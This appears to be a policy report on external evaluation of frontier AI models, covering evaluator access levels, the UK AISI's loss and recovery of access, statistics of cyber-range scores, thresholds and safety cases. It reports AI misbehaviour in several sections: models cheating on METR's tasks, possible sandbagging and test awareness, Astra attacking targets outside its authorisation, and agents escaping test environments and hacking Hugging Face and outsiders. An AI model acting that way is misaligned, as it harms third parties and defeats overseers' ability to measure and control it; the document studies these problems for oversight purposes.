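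The selection problem carries over to AI testing and is probably worse there. The FDA chooses when to convene a committee, while a developer under a voluntary agreement may choose which models outsiders test, for how long, and whether they return. A high rate of agreement with invited testers would provide little evidence about the models they were not invited to test.

A narrow technical fix resembles the NTSB's better inspection criteria, and a recommendation to delay a valuable model resembles advice to stop fishing a stock. If AI developers also follow advice less often when it is expensive, outside testers should find it much easier to get a developer to repair a safeguard than to postpone a launch. Researchers could check this prediction. The analogy is imperfect because a developer may want to repair safeguards for its own reasons, in which case the tester has less influence on the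 repair than it appears.

Process tracing is the most practical method for AI for now, since the important decisions are few and differ a lot from one another. Even timing alone can help. The US export-control decision of June 2026 came days after CAISI's tests, so the open question is whether the results reached the decision-makers.

Developers and governments could make influence much easier to measure by writing down what they intend to do before an outside report arrives, and again after they have read it. The first document would directly estimate the missing term in Dahl's formula, which is what they would have done without the report. An official who expects a critical report might slant the first document, and other events could change the plans before the second, so the two should be written as close together as possible.

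## How evaluators get access to models and company information

Outside evaluators can report only on what they can see, and they get access to models and company records in four ways. Under a *voluntary agreement*, a developer gives access or information that no law requires it to give. A regulator with the right powers can demand access or information. Anyone can test a product that is on public sale. A developer can also let evaluators work inside the company with access much like an employee's.

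| Route | Model behaviour | Versions without safeguards | Training records | Use inside the company | Who can end the access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary agreement | Yes, often before release | Sometimes | A broad outline at most | Little | The developer, or a government with a hold over it |
| Legal power | Yes | If the law covers them | If the law covers them | If the law covers it | Lawmakers or courts |
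| Public product | Yes, after release | Only for open-weight models | Only what the developer publishes | None | The developer, except for open-weight models |
| Employee-like access | Yes | Yes | As far as the agreement allows | Yes | The developer |

### What each level of access allows an evaluator to conclude

Evaluators' access can range from a chat window to the model's inner workings. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) divide access into what testers can do with the model, what the developer tells them about it, and how long they have.

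*Black-box access* lets testers send prompts and read the answers, but not look inside the model. A good agreement gives them more than a customer gets. The developer may supply a "helpful-only" version, which lacks the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. It may switch off the separate filters, called classifiers, that screen prompts and answers. It may also show the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. This access helps testers tell whether a model failed a dangerous task because it lacked the skill or because it refused.

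Black-box testing can miss rare behavior because testers see only the answers they happen to sample. Suppose a model gives a working answer to a dangerous question once in 1,000 attempts. A tester who asks 100 times has about a 90% chance (0.999^100) of seeing no working answer, and may conclude that the model can't give one. She would need about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing one, and that covers only one phrasing of one question.

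*Grey-box access* reduces this problem. Testers may see log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to produce each word or part of a word, so they need fewer samples to estimate how often it would give a certain answer. They may also fine-tune the model by training it further on their own data. This can reveal abilities that prompting misses, so it gives a more reliable upper limit on what the model can do.

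*White-box access* covers the whole model. Testers can read and change the numbers it computes as it runs, and can set their own objective when they train it further. On open models, these methods have proved the most useful for uncovering harmful behaviour and possible sandbagging (deliberate underperformance on a test). As of January 2026, outside evaluators had not tried them on closed models.

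Charnock and colleagues combine the three parts into three access levels, each of which includes everything in the level before:

| Level | Model access | Company information | Time | What an evaluator can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, including versions without safeguards | Outline of the training data; details of safeguards; assertions about internal tests | At least 20 business days | Whether the model has obvious vulnerabilities |
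| AL2 | Fine-tuning, log-probabilities, classifier responses | Methods behind the internal tests; more about how the model is set up | At least 20 business days | How capable the model is, with more confidence, and how its safeguards stand up to targeted attacks |
| AL3 | White-box | Full internal test reports; detailed breakdown of the training data | More than 20 business days | The most accurate estimate of the model's limits, and whether the company's own results hold up |

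The paper suggests AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, AL2 for big jumps in capability, and AL3 for cases such as when a release decision depends on the results. By that standard, the tests most likely to change a release decision require AL3 access, which developers of closed models had not yet given to anyone outside their companies.

Actual access can fall short even of AL1. Outside evaluators had a week or less with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. With three weeks or less, testers mostly have to reuse existing tests and usually lack time to build new ones or repeat those that failed. Longer testing can delay a release, however, and the model may change so much in the meantime that the developer releases something different from what the evaluators tested.

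Evaluators can only partly make up for less of one kind of access with more of another. Log-probabilities, for example, save time because testers need fewer samples. But a hidden backdoor, which is a behaviour set off only by a secret trigger, is very hard to find by prompting, however much the developer discloses about the model's training data. Full internal records are also of little use if evaluators have only five days to read them.

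Charnock and colleagues proposed the three levels using public information, so some evaluators may have had deeper access than they assumed. The code calls for "appropriate" access without defining the term, so the paper's mapping of its levels to the code is one interpretation. Still, the paper's claim that companies could provide AL2 access is plausible, since developers have already provided most of its components separately.

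### What stays hidden on each route

Testers can learn a lot under a voluntary agreement, even though the developer sets the terms. OpenAI and Anthropic gave UK AISI and CAISI several versions of their safeguards, along with design details, known vulnerabilities and classifier scores, which helped the testers find weak points. Developers have been much less open about training data, and Charnock and colleagues found none that had disclosed more than the AL1 outline. Developers sometimes give evaluators only an assurance about internal test results. OpenAI, for example, told METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's own, but an evaluator cannot check such a statement without the underlying results.

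Testing the public product requires no agreement, so the developer has less say over what the tester does or publishes. But the safeguards on a released model can hide what it could do without them, and query limits may leave too few results for a statistically sound conclusion. Any danger the tester finds has already reached the public. Open-weight models avoid some of these limits because anyone who downloads one gets white-box access that the developer can't revoke, but this access also comes only after release. Public testing is becoming less available for the most capable closed models. Anthropic restricted Mythos 5.1, released in September 2026, to approved partners, so most evaluators had no public product to test.

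A regulator with legal powers can obtain records that a company would never volunteer. The EU AI Office's powers under the AI Act also don't depend on a company's continued consent. However, a regulator has to know what to ask for. It may not think to request the results of an internal test it has never heard of, and a company can answer a vague request narrowly.

Evaluators get the deepest access through an *embedded assessment*, in which independent evaluators have employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents. They can see how the company uses a model internally before outsiders know the model exists, and whether staff follow the company's own safety rules. Companies worry about leaks, including that evaluators who work with several developers will carry know-how from one to another. Other industries handle similar risks with accounts that expire automatically, on-site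 document rooms and visitor screening. Employees may still leave things out, and a confidentiality agreement can keep the findings from the public. The company can also end the arrangement, unless a contract or law prevents it.

### The American arrangements

OpenAI and Anthropic made voluntary agreements with CAISI in 2024. Google, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). A spokesperson said at the time that the two older agreements had been updated. The White House had prioritized rapid innovation until then, and the announcement came a day after reports that it was considering whether to require clearance for new models.

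In June, President Trump signed an executive order to create a "voluntary process" for developers to share models with the government 30 days before a wider release. The order ruled out turning this into a licensing regime. But OpenAI executives pointed out in a briefing that the process did not exist yet (*OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them*).

Two White House offices asked OpenAI to initially limit GPT-5.6 to a small set of government-approved partners, according to a single unnamed source in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). This was apparently the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. The export controls on Mythos and Fable were only two weeks old, so OpenAI had good reason to treat the request as more than a suggestion.

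By July, the government was also deciding which organisations could use frontier models early, according to two unnamed people who spoke to CNBC and were cited in The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*. The White House described participation as voluntary.

The administration announced on 3 August that it had finished the testing framework behind the "voluntary process". The framework concerns models' hacking abilities, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026), and reportedly covers only closed models (*Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release*, TechCentral.ie, 2026). The White House did not release the document, the testing metrics or a start date (*White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, Wang, 2026), and would not say who had seen the framework (*The White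 House says its AI framework is done*, Constantin, 2026). CBS News reported on 10 September that the framework was still unpublished, and it is unclear whether the White House has released it since.

Keeping the tests secret may be justified, because developers could train their models to pass known tests. But that does not justify secrecy about who runs the tests, how long they last and what happens after a bad result. Without those details, outsiders cannot tell which level of access the government's testers get, or whether their findings can affect a release.

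### UK AISI loses access and gets some of it back

Until September 2026, UK AISI got enough access to models without a legal power to demand it. Around the end of August, it tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before the public release.

On 1 September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to UK AISI. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release testing. Anthropic's announcement said that only a set of US organisations had the model, and that it was working with the US government to expand access. Unnamed British officials told the Financial Times they saw signs of a wider protectionist shift among American technology companies. Bloomberg reported that Anthropic had given the institute no explanation.

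The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, confirmed the gap in a letter to the chair of a House of Commons committee. He wrote that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the US had access to Mythos 5.1. As quoted in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, he also stressed that the institute could still test "a range of models that represent industry-wide capability jumps", and he gave GPT-6 Astra as an example.

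On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the US government had reviewed them. According to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*, the report relied on two unnamed sources, a person familiar with the matter and a senior administration official. They said that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and was meant to secure American systems before partners received the models. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, noted that an unnamed British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. The White House and the two companies did not confirm it publicly.

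This request may be why UK AISI did not get Mythos 5.1. Politico reported that Anthropic appeared to have complied so far, which would fit. But the senior official it cited also said the policy had been for the US to review every new frontier model first. If so, American officials must have finished reviewing GPT-6 Astra, or made an exception for it, before the British tested it. Anthropic may also have had its own reasons for keeping Mythos 5.1 inside the US.

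The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had reversed its request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The next day the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, "including Gemini 4 Argon". He said his government had spent weeks working with the US government and the developers to "retain access" to models before release, according to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*. His statement comes close to officially acknowledging that access had been at risk, although The Indian Express pointed out that ministers never confirmed the institute had lost access more widely.

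Cavanaugh and Camilleri write in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026) that access was restored after 17 days. That is the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports, so it depends on when journalists found out. The White House may have made its request well before 24 September, and the institute had already been without Mythos 5.1 since the start of the month.

How much access the institute has regained is also uncertain. The only model Narayan named, Gemini 4 Argon, belongs to Google, which was not one of the two companies in the reported request. Tests of a Google model are weak evidence that OpenAI and Anthropic are sharing their new models again. Narayan said he was "very confident" that the institute could test the latest generation, but he said a country reliant on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according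 to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

The British government has not made the arrangement a legal requirement. After OpenAI's agents had hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, the chair of another Commons committee wrote to Narayan on 4 September to ask whether voluntary commitments were still enough (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). At the end of November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, was still asking companies to be transparent and offering them the institute's help with independent evaluation (10 Downing Street, *We need to draw a line in the sand*).

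### Whether reliance on goodwill makes evaluators cautious

Critics of voluntary access worry about more than sudden withdrawal. An evaluator who needs the developer's next model has a reason to go easy on the current one. Suppose that a blunt report is worth B to the evaluator, that publishing it raises the chance of losing access by p, and that future access is worth V. She gains by publishing only if:

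B > p × V

Early access is so valuable to an institute built around it that even a small chance of losing it could lead the institute to soften its wording, leave out a finding or accept a week of testing without complaint, even if no company threatens it. The institute may also hesitate to criticise the US government, now that Washington can apparently interrupt its access to models.

The public evidence for this is thin. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports that British officials played down the September request, but a government that wants good relations with Washington would probably have done that anyway. There is some evidence against it, because shortly before the request UK AISI published an account of "unsanctioned agent behaviour" by Anthropic's Mythos 5. That is imperfect evidence of the institute's willingness to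 publish criticism, since Anthropic had already admitted that its agents had escaped test environments and breached other organisations. The loss of Mythos 5.1 is unlikely to have been punishment for that publication, because Anthropic kept the model from every organisation outside the US.

Supporters of voluntary access reply that it has been faster and deeper than access under a statutory power might be. UK AISI began testing without waiting for Parliament to pass a law, and developers have given it details of their safeguards that a company's lawyers might refuse to hand to a regulator. A firm that cooperates voluntarily can answer an engineer's question the same afternoon, but it may want its lawyers to approve the answer first if that answer could become evidence in an enforcement case.

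This reply is reasonable on the depth of access but weaker on the time allowed. The EU code's 20 business days are far longer than the week or less that evaluators had with Claude Sonnet 4.5, though this comparison favors the legal route because it sets a commitment against what happened in practice. Voluntary access may also work partly because of the threat of regulation, and American developers have seen the effects of export controls.

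A British statute might not have secured access to Mythos 5.1 either. Such a law would most naturally apply to models offered in Britain, and Anthropic was not offering this one there. If the US government had formally barred Anthropic from sharing the model, the company would have faced conflicting orders from two governments, and the US has more power over the company. A statute would work better against a developer that withholds a model it sells to British customers.

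A law could guarantee a minimum, such as black-box access for 20 business days, and leave developers free to give more, though they might treat the minimum as the maximum. An institute can also reduce its dependence on developers without a new law. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want UK AISI to do more work that does not need privileged access, such as building tools for the British assurance industry and researching ways to trace what AI agents do. This would lower V in the formula, so the institute would lose less by publishing something a developer dislikes.

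Drafts would be the best evidence of whether evaluators write cautiously to keep their access. If evaluators show a report to the developer before publishing it, researchers could compare the versions from before and after that review to see whether the changes corrected errors or only softened the conclusions. They could also compare how the same institute writes about closed models, which it needs permission to test, with how it writes about open-weight ones. Differences in access would complicate that comparison, since testers who see more also find more. A public list of refused and withdrawn access, with dates and reasons, would show whether refusals tend to follow criticism.

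To compare voluntary access with a legal power to require it, researchers need cases in which a developer gives the same model to UK AISI by agreement and to the EU AI Office under the AI Act. Both bodies could record when they asked for access, when it began, how long it lasted, which of the three levels it reached and what the developer refused. If UK AISI regularly got access earlier and saw more, the case for voluntary access would be much stronger. If the AI Office got as much access just as quickly, Britain would have little reason to keep relying on permission that a company or a foreign government can withdraw.

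## How test results become findings that a decision-maker can use

Even an evaluator with good access to a model starts with only a score, such as "3 successes in 10 attempts." Before a minister can do much with that score, someone has to make four judgments that go beyond it: what the model can do, what harm might follow, whether that harm crosses a *threshold* (a level of capability or risk, set in advance, at which a stated action is due), and what to do about it.

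| Step | Example | Judgment added | Who should make it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | The model finished a simulated attack in 3 of 10 attempts | What counts as success, and how much computing to allow | Testers |
| Claim about capability | It can attack a small, poorly defended network by itself | Whether the result would hold on similar networks | Testers, with other specialists checking |
| Claim about risk | Criminals could use it to break into some real companies | Who would get the model, and how well real targets defend themselves | Specialists in the harm, such as a cyber-security agency |
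| Comparison with a threshold | The risk is too high for an open release | How much risk is acceptable, and how much doubt | Ministers, legislators or regulators, though developers often do it now |
| Recommendation | Limit the model to approved users | What each option would cost, and who would pay | An adviser can propose it, but someone accountable should decide |

Risk-management standards in other industries make a similar separation. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes a sequence in which an organisation first sets its criteria for acceptable risk, then estimates how likely and how severe the harm is, and only then compares the estimate with the criteria.

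### A simulated attack on a company network

UK AISI built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones" and estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete the 32 steps required to take it over. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts.

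Luck matters a lot in ten attempts. The Wilson interval, a standard way to put a range around a success rate, is:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of attempts, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For 3 successes in 10 attempts, the interval is (0.492 ± 0.343) / 1.384, or about 11% to 60%. For 6 in 10, it is about 31% to 83%.

The two ranges overlap heavily. If the nine successes had fallen at random among the 20 attempts, the newer version would have got six or more of them about 18% of the time, so the scores on this network don't establish that it is better. There is other evidence that it is. In 3 of 10 attempts, it finished a second simulated network, "Cooling Tower", which no model had finished before. But these results don't justify telling a minister that the model's hacking ability has doubled.

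The official can safely say that the model can carry out a long attack from start to finish on a network like this one, because a single success would show that. UK AISI concluded that Mythos Preview was "at least capable" of attacking small, weakly defended systems once it had access to the network. "At least" is appropriate because the testers stopped each attempt at 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write), and performance was still improving then.

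The model succeeded in 30% of its attempts on a simulated network with no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so 30% is not the chance that a real attack would succeed. The interval of 11% to 60% covers only the luck involved in repeated attempts on this one network. Its width doesn't depend on how closely the simulation resembles a real company's network.

The model's seven failures aren't reassuring either, because an attacker can try again. If each attempt succeeds 30% of the time, independently of the others, five attempts give an 83% chance of at least one success. Even with an 11% success rate, the chance is 44%. A good security team might notice the first failed attempt and end the attack, but the test didn't measure that. A score of 0 out of 10 would also have been weak evidence of safety, because the Wilson interval for the success rate would run up to 28%.

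### From capability to risk

Judging what a model's capabilities might lead to requires knowledge of the world outside the test. In Britain, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber-security agency, supplies some of this knowledge.

UK AISI's harder network, "Zero Energy", has stronger security and no deliberately planted route for an attacker. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke through in all 12 of its attempts and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The Wilson interval for a success rate of 12 out of 12 is 76% to 100%, so an official would learn very little from a few more attempts. The remaining doubts are about how closely the test resembled a real attack. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026)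 explains that the models ran without their safeguards, no security team was responding, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than the testers intended.

The NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, said the result did not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. But given the security practices his agency commonly sees, he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks without human help. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* also reports his view that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. His assessment of the risk depends on knowledge of British companies that model testing cannot provide.

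According to the research group Epoch AI, sceptics argue that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests, yet its launch did not lead to a catastrophe. This is a fair objection to predicting disaster from a high score alone. It is weaker evidence that the risk is low, because attackers need time to adopt a new tool and victims may never learn how someone got in.

### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

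Suppose that a model is dangerous with probability p. Releasing a dangerous model costs M, restricting a harmless one costs F, and restriction prevents the harm completely. Restriction then has the lower expected cost if:

p × M > (1 − p) × F, which is the same as p > F / (F + M)

If a missed danger is nine times as bad as a needless restriction, it makes sense to restrict a model once the probability that it is dangerous exceeds 10%. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the probability has to exceed 50%. Two officials who agree that the probability is 20% can therefore reach opposite decisions because they weigh the mistakes differently, even if neither has misread the evidence.

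Tests help estimate p, but they can't determine the ratio of M to F, which depends on how to weigh, for instance, a hospital whose systems go down against thousands of firms that have to wait for a useful product. Setting that ratio is a policy decision, even when an evaluator does it.

Evaluators sometimes turn measurements into a judgement about risk in a single phrase. In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR estimated that the model's *50% time horizon*, the length of task (in human working time) that it completes half the time, was between 75 and 350 minutes. METR had previously judged that small improvements on GPT-5 were unlikely to be dangerous, and the new model was on trend, so METR called it a "low-risk incremental improvement". The reasoning is easy to follow, but someone more worried about AI could accept every measurement and still disagree that the risk is low.

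UK AISI tries to avoid telling decision-makers what to do. Its 2025 report on trends in AI was "not intended to make policy recommendations", according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. The institute does advise people who run networks, for example to install security updates, but that is much less contentious than telling a company to hold back a model.

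Developers set thresholds in their own safety frameworks, the policies that state which risks they test for and how they will respond. OpenAI announced on 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out "critical" hacking capabilities in Astra.

"Cannot rule out" is a demanding standard, because under it a model counts as dangerous until there is good evidence that it isn't. If the threshold were 50% success on The Last Ones, a rule based on the score alone would clear the early Mythos Preview, which scored 30%. But the interval reached 60%, so a rule that required testers to rule out 50% would stop it. About 25 attempts at the same success rate would bring the top of the interval down to 50%. Cost doesn't justify running fewer, since a full attempt with Anthropic's older Opus 4.5 or 4.6 cost only about $85, according to The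 Decoder. The time available before a release may be a tighter limit.

### A score that depends on how testers treat cheating

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. The model often cheated, by exploiting faults in the test environment or using strategies that the task prohibited, and METR detected this more often than with any other public model it had tested in the same way. Its estimate depended on what it did with those attempts:

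| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR's tasks can reliably measure |

METR does not consider any of these a robust measurement. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure can understate the model's ability, because the model might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Excluding all such attempts removes several of the long tasks that are most informative about a very capable model.

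The choice could decide whether a model is released, even though it looks like a technical convention. If the threshold were 50 hours, Sol would be under it by the standard method and over it by the other two. Jasanoff's objection applies here, since a choice made during the scientific work can settle the policy question.

METR nonetheless judged that Sol was not significantly beyond other leading models and did not meet OpenAI's "critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. People deciding whether to release the model could reasonably rely on METR's judgment, but they should know that it depends partly on OpenAI's own figures and not on a successful outside measurement. METR also warns that its work, done under a confidentiality agreement, is not robust formal oversight.

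The cheating is a more solid finding than any of the time horizons, and a good reason not to let the model check its own work on an important task. METR was also somewhat reassured that OpenAI had noticed and reported such behaviour, because the company would probably notice something worse. But METR says it could become more concerned if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. An official therefore can't tell from a fall in reported incidents alone whether models are behaving better or hiding their misbehaviour better. Telling these apart requires deep access to the company's internal systems.

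### Two tests that disagree about Astra

UK AISI tested whether models would attack targets outside their assignment. GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which tampers with software that other people rely on, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5 (Help Net Security, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to*, 2026). The tests were simulated, so no real system was at risk, and the classifiers that normally block this activity were off. Astra often asked for permission first and got an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval. It still occasionally completed an attack after the testers changed its instructions to explicitly limit it to certain local systems.

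OpenAI got the opposite ranking from its own test, which also left out the safeguards used in the released product. Sol went beyond its authorised targets in 48% of cases and Astra in none.

Both results may be correct. OpenAI's test covered what models do when a task is difficult or impossible, and was based on what OpenAI learned when its agents hacked Hugging Face. If OpenAI also used those lessons to train Astra, the model could do well in that situation and badly in a less familiar one. UK AISI warns that its own methods have a similar gap, because information about past incidents doesn't help testers find new kinds of failure.

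However, the attack on outsiders is more informative about safety than the perfect score. If Astra attacks outsiders in even one realistic situation, the claim that it stays within its authorised targets is false, but a perfect score in another situation doesn't show that it always stays within them.

Neither percentage is an estimate of how often the released model will attack someone. The British result is more useful for setting the conditions of a release than for deciding whether to release the model. It supports keeping the classifiers on, isolating the model from systems it doesn't need, and monitoring what it does. It would also justify refusing a customer who wanted Astra without those protections.

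### Test recognition and differences in method

UK AISI named the model's awareness of the simulation as the main limitation of its Astra results. The resulting bias is hard to correct for because it could go either way. A model that recognises a simulation might attack more freely because nobody will get hurt, or behave well because it is being watched.

The institute had already run into this problem when Anthropic's Mythos 5 took action against real outsiders during a test. According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), the researchers were unsure "to what extent it believed it was in a fictional test scenario". Testers can look for signs in a model's writing that it recognises a test, though it might recognise one without writing anything about it. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) looked for such signs when they tested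 whether Anthropic's models would sabotage safety research, and found less unprompted awareness of being tested in a preview of Opus 4.5 than in Sonnet 4.5.

Evaluators also use different methods, so a minister who reads two reports may get two impressions of the same model. GPT-6 Astra has a perfect record on Zero Energy, but when the security company Irregular tested it on real software and hardware, it failed most of the medium and hard challenges and all of those in the most difficult category (*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*). Astra clearly outperformed Sol in both sets of tests, which is a safer conclusion than either absolute score.

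Even one institute can use very different token limits. UK AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens when it measures how fast their hacking skills improve, so that it can compare results over time, but allows up to 100 million on its simulated networks. Results under the lower limit understate what a model can do for an attacker who lets it run longer. Testers reporting to decision-makers should state how much computing the model was allowed, which safeguards were on, and how they treated cheating.

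### Results that arrive after release

UK AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, but published the supply-chain results on 28 September, 25 days after OpenAI began rolling out the model. The Zero Energy results came out on 1 December, about two weeks after GPT-6.2 Astra was released, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. The prime minister saw them before publication. OpenAI may also have received results in time, since these dates show only when they were published.

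A late result can still help companies defend their networks, inform the next release, or justify restricting a closed model that is already on sale. It is far less useful for an open-weight model, because nobody can recall the copies people have downloaded.

Early results may not apply to later versions of a model. One version of Mythos Preview had 3 successes, and a later version with the same name had 6. OpenAI pointed out that the institute had tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, and that the public version has stricter safeguards. An approval should therefore name the exact version and safeguards it covers, and lapse if the developer changes either substantially.

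### How much evidence regulation should wait for

People who want regulators to wait fear lasting rules built on weak science, and the instability of the measurements makes that fear reasonable. METR's estimate for Sol varied more than twentyfold depending on one scoring decision. In November 2025, UK AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months; by February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and the next two models exceeded both trends. A law written around any of these numbers would soon have looked arbitrary. Testers can correct a web page in an afternoon, but a legislature may take years to correct a statute, and in the meantime companies may have to delay useful products or spend money on tests that no longer mean much.

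The argument against a government waiting is that developers meanwhile go on releasing models by their own standards, and the missing evidence may arrive as an accident. The EPA relied on animal studies of carcinogens for the same reason. AI can also advance faster than testers expect. UK AISI spent five months building Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break through, but GPT-6.2 Astra did so on its first attempt, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The NCSC expects open-weight models with similar hacking skills during 2027, so some protective measures will be much less useful if they come after that.

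Much of the disagreement depends on whether better evidence would arrive in time and whether a mistaken rule would be easy to undo. Waiting a week for 15 more attempts on a simulated network makes sense if the result could change the decision. But scientific agreement on what time horizons mean could take longer to reach than the models in question stay in use. A temporary limit on access also needs less evidence than a permanent ban, because it is easier to undo.

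The objection that the science of AI testing is too weak to support regulation is most convincing against laws that set a particular test score. It is much less convincing against rules that require developers to test their models and disclose the results, because those rules would produce the evidence that is widely said to be missing.

### Thresholds and safety cases

When a threshold is fixed in advance, people argue about acceptable risk before anyone knows whose model it will affect. This makes it harder for a company to loosen its standard just before a profitable launch. To work, the threshold has to specify the test, the computing budget, what happens if the result is uncertain, and what action follows if a model crosses it.

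A threshold can remain in place after the tests behind it are no longer hard enough. Mythos Preview solved the six longest tasks in UK AISI's narrower set of hacking tests on every attempt, even with the limit of 2.5 million tokens, so those tasks could not measure how much further its abilities went. A company can also rewrite a threshold it set for itself, while a legal threshold would be harder to change, even if it turned out to be wrong.

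A *safety case* requires less certainty about which test to use. UK AISI defines it as a structured argument that an AI system is safe in one specific setting, either during training or in use. The developer states an overall claim, breaks it into smaller claims, and gives evidence for each. Reviewers then look for the weakest one. The developer has to show that the system is safe enough, even if nobody has proved it dangerous.

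A developer might claim that offering GPT-6 Astra to the public would not substantially increase successful cyber-attacks. The simplest supporting argument is that the model lacks the ability, and UK AISI published a template for such "inability" arguments in 2024. After Zero Energy, that argument would be very hard to make for Astra. The developer would instead have to argue that its safeguards block dangerous requests, that attackers can't easily get around them, and that the model won't attack anyone on its own initiative. The 29.2% result is evidence against the last point unless the safeguards also stop that behaviour.

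The claim about attackers still requires a policy decision. In December 2025, the British government reported that the safeguards of every system its institute had tested could be bypassed, although the time needed to find a general bypass had risen from minutes to several hours between generations of models. A developer can therefore honestly claim that breaking its safeguards takes a skilled team a certain number of hours, which testers can check, but not that the safeguards are unbreakable. Someone then has to decide how many hours are enough, and the developer makes that decision if it both writes and approves the safety case.

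## Who controls the money, staff and publications of public evaluators

A government institute can test a model thoroughly and write a clear report but still have no effect on decisions, because other people can choose its head, set its budget, and decide whom it reports to and whether it may publish.

| Lever | How it changes what others learn | CAISI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment of the head | The head chooses what to test and which findings to press, and a dismissal warns the successor | One director lasted four days, the next three months |
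| Budget | Less money means fewer specialists, and some tests never happen | $10 million from Congress, plus a loan |
| Reporting line | The superior sees results first, and can pass them on, hold them back or ask for softer wording | A shift from the Commerce Department towards the White House |
| Permission to publish | Without it, only officials can compare the findings with the decision | Officials halted public assessments in June |

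Whoever controls an evaluator's money, staff or publications can limit what ministers learn without falsifying any result. An institute with too few engineers, for example, would not have built a test as hard as UK AISI's Zero Energy, and its minister would not have learned that models can pass it.

Permission to publish matters most, because it lets outsiders see how officials use the other three. When an institute publishes regularly, readers can notice if its reports become vaguer after a new director arrives. Without any publications, they can't tell a timid director from a bold one.

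### Two directors in four months

The Trump administration pushed out Collin Burns four days after he became CAISI's director in April 2026, according to SAN's *Third AI leader out in a year*. Financial Express' *Who is Chris Fall?* cites a Washington Post report that Burns lost the job after the White House realised he had been a researcher at Anthropic. The administration was already in open conflict with Anthropic, which the Pentagon had effectively blacklisted in February for refusing to loosen its safeguards on autonomous weapons and surveillance.

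Burns's dismissal looks more like part of the quarrel with Anthropic than an attempt to keep the testers independent of industry. It is reasonable not to let a former Anthropic employee judge Anthropic's models, but a neutral conflict-of-interest rule could have kept Burns away from those tests and left him in charge of the rest. The same concern applies to people from other developers, yet Paul Christiano, who once led model alignment at OpenAI, was still CAISI's head of AI safety in July, according to Transformer.

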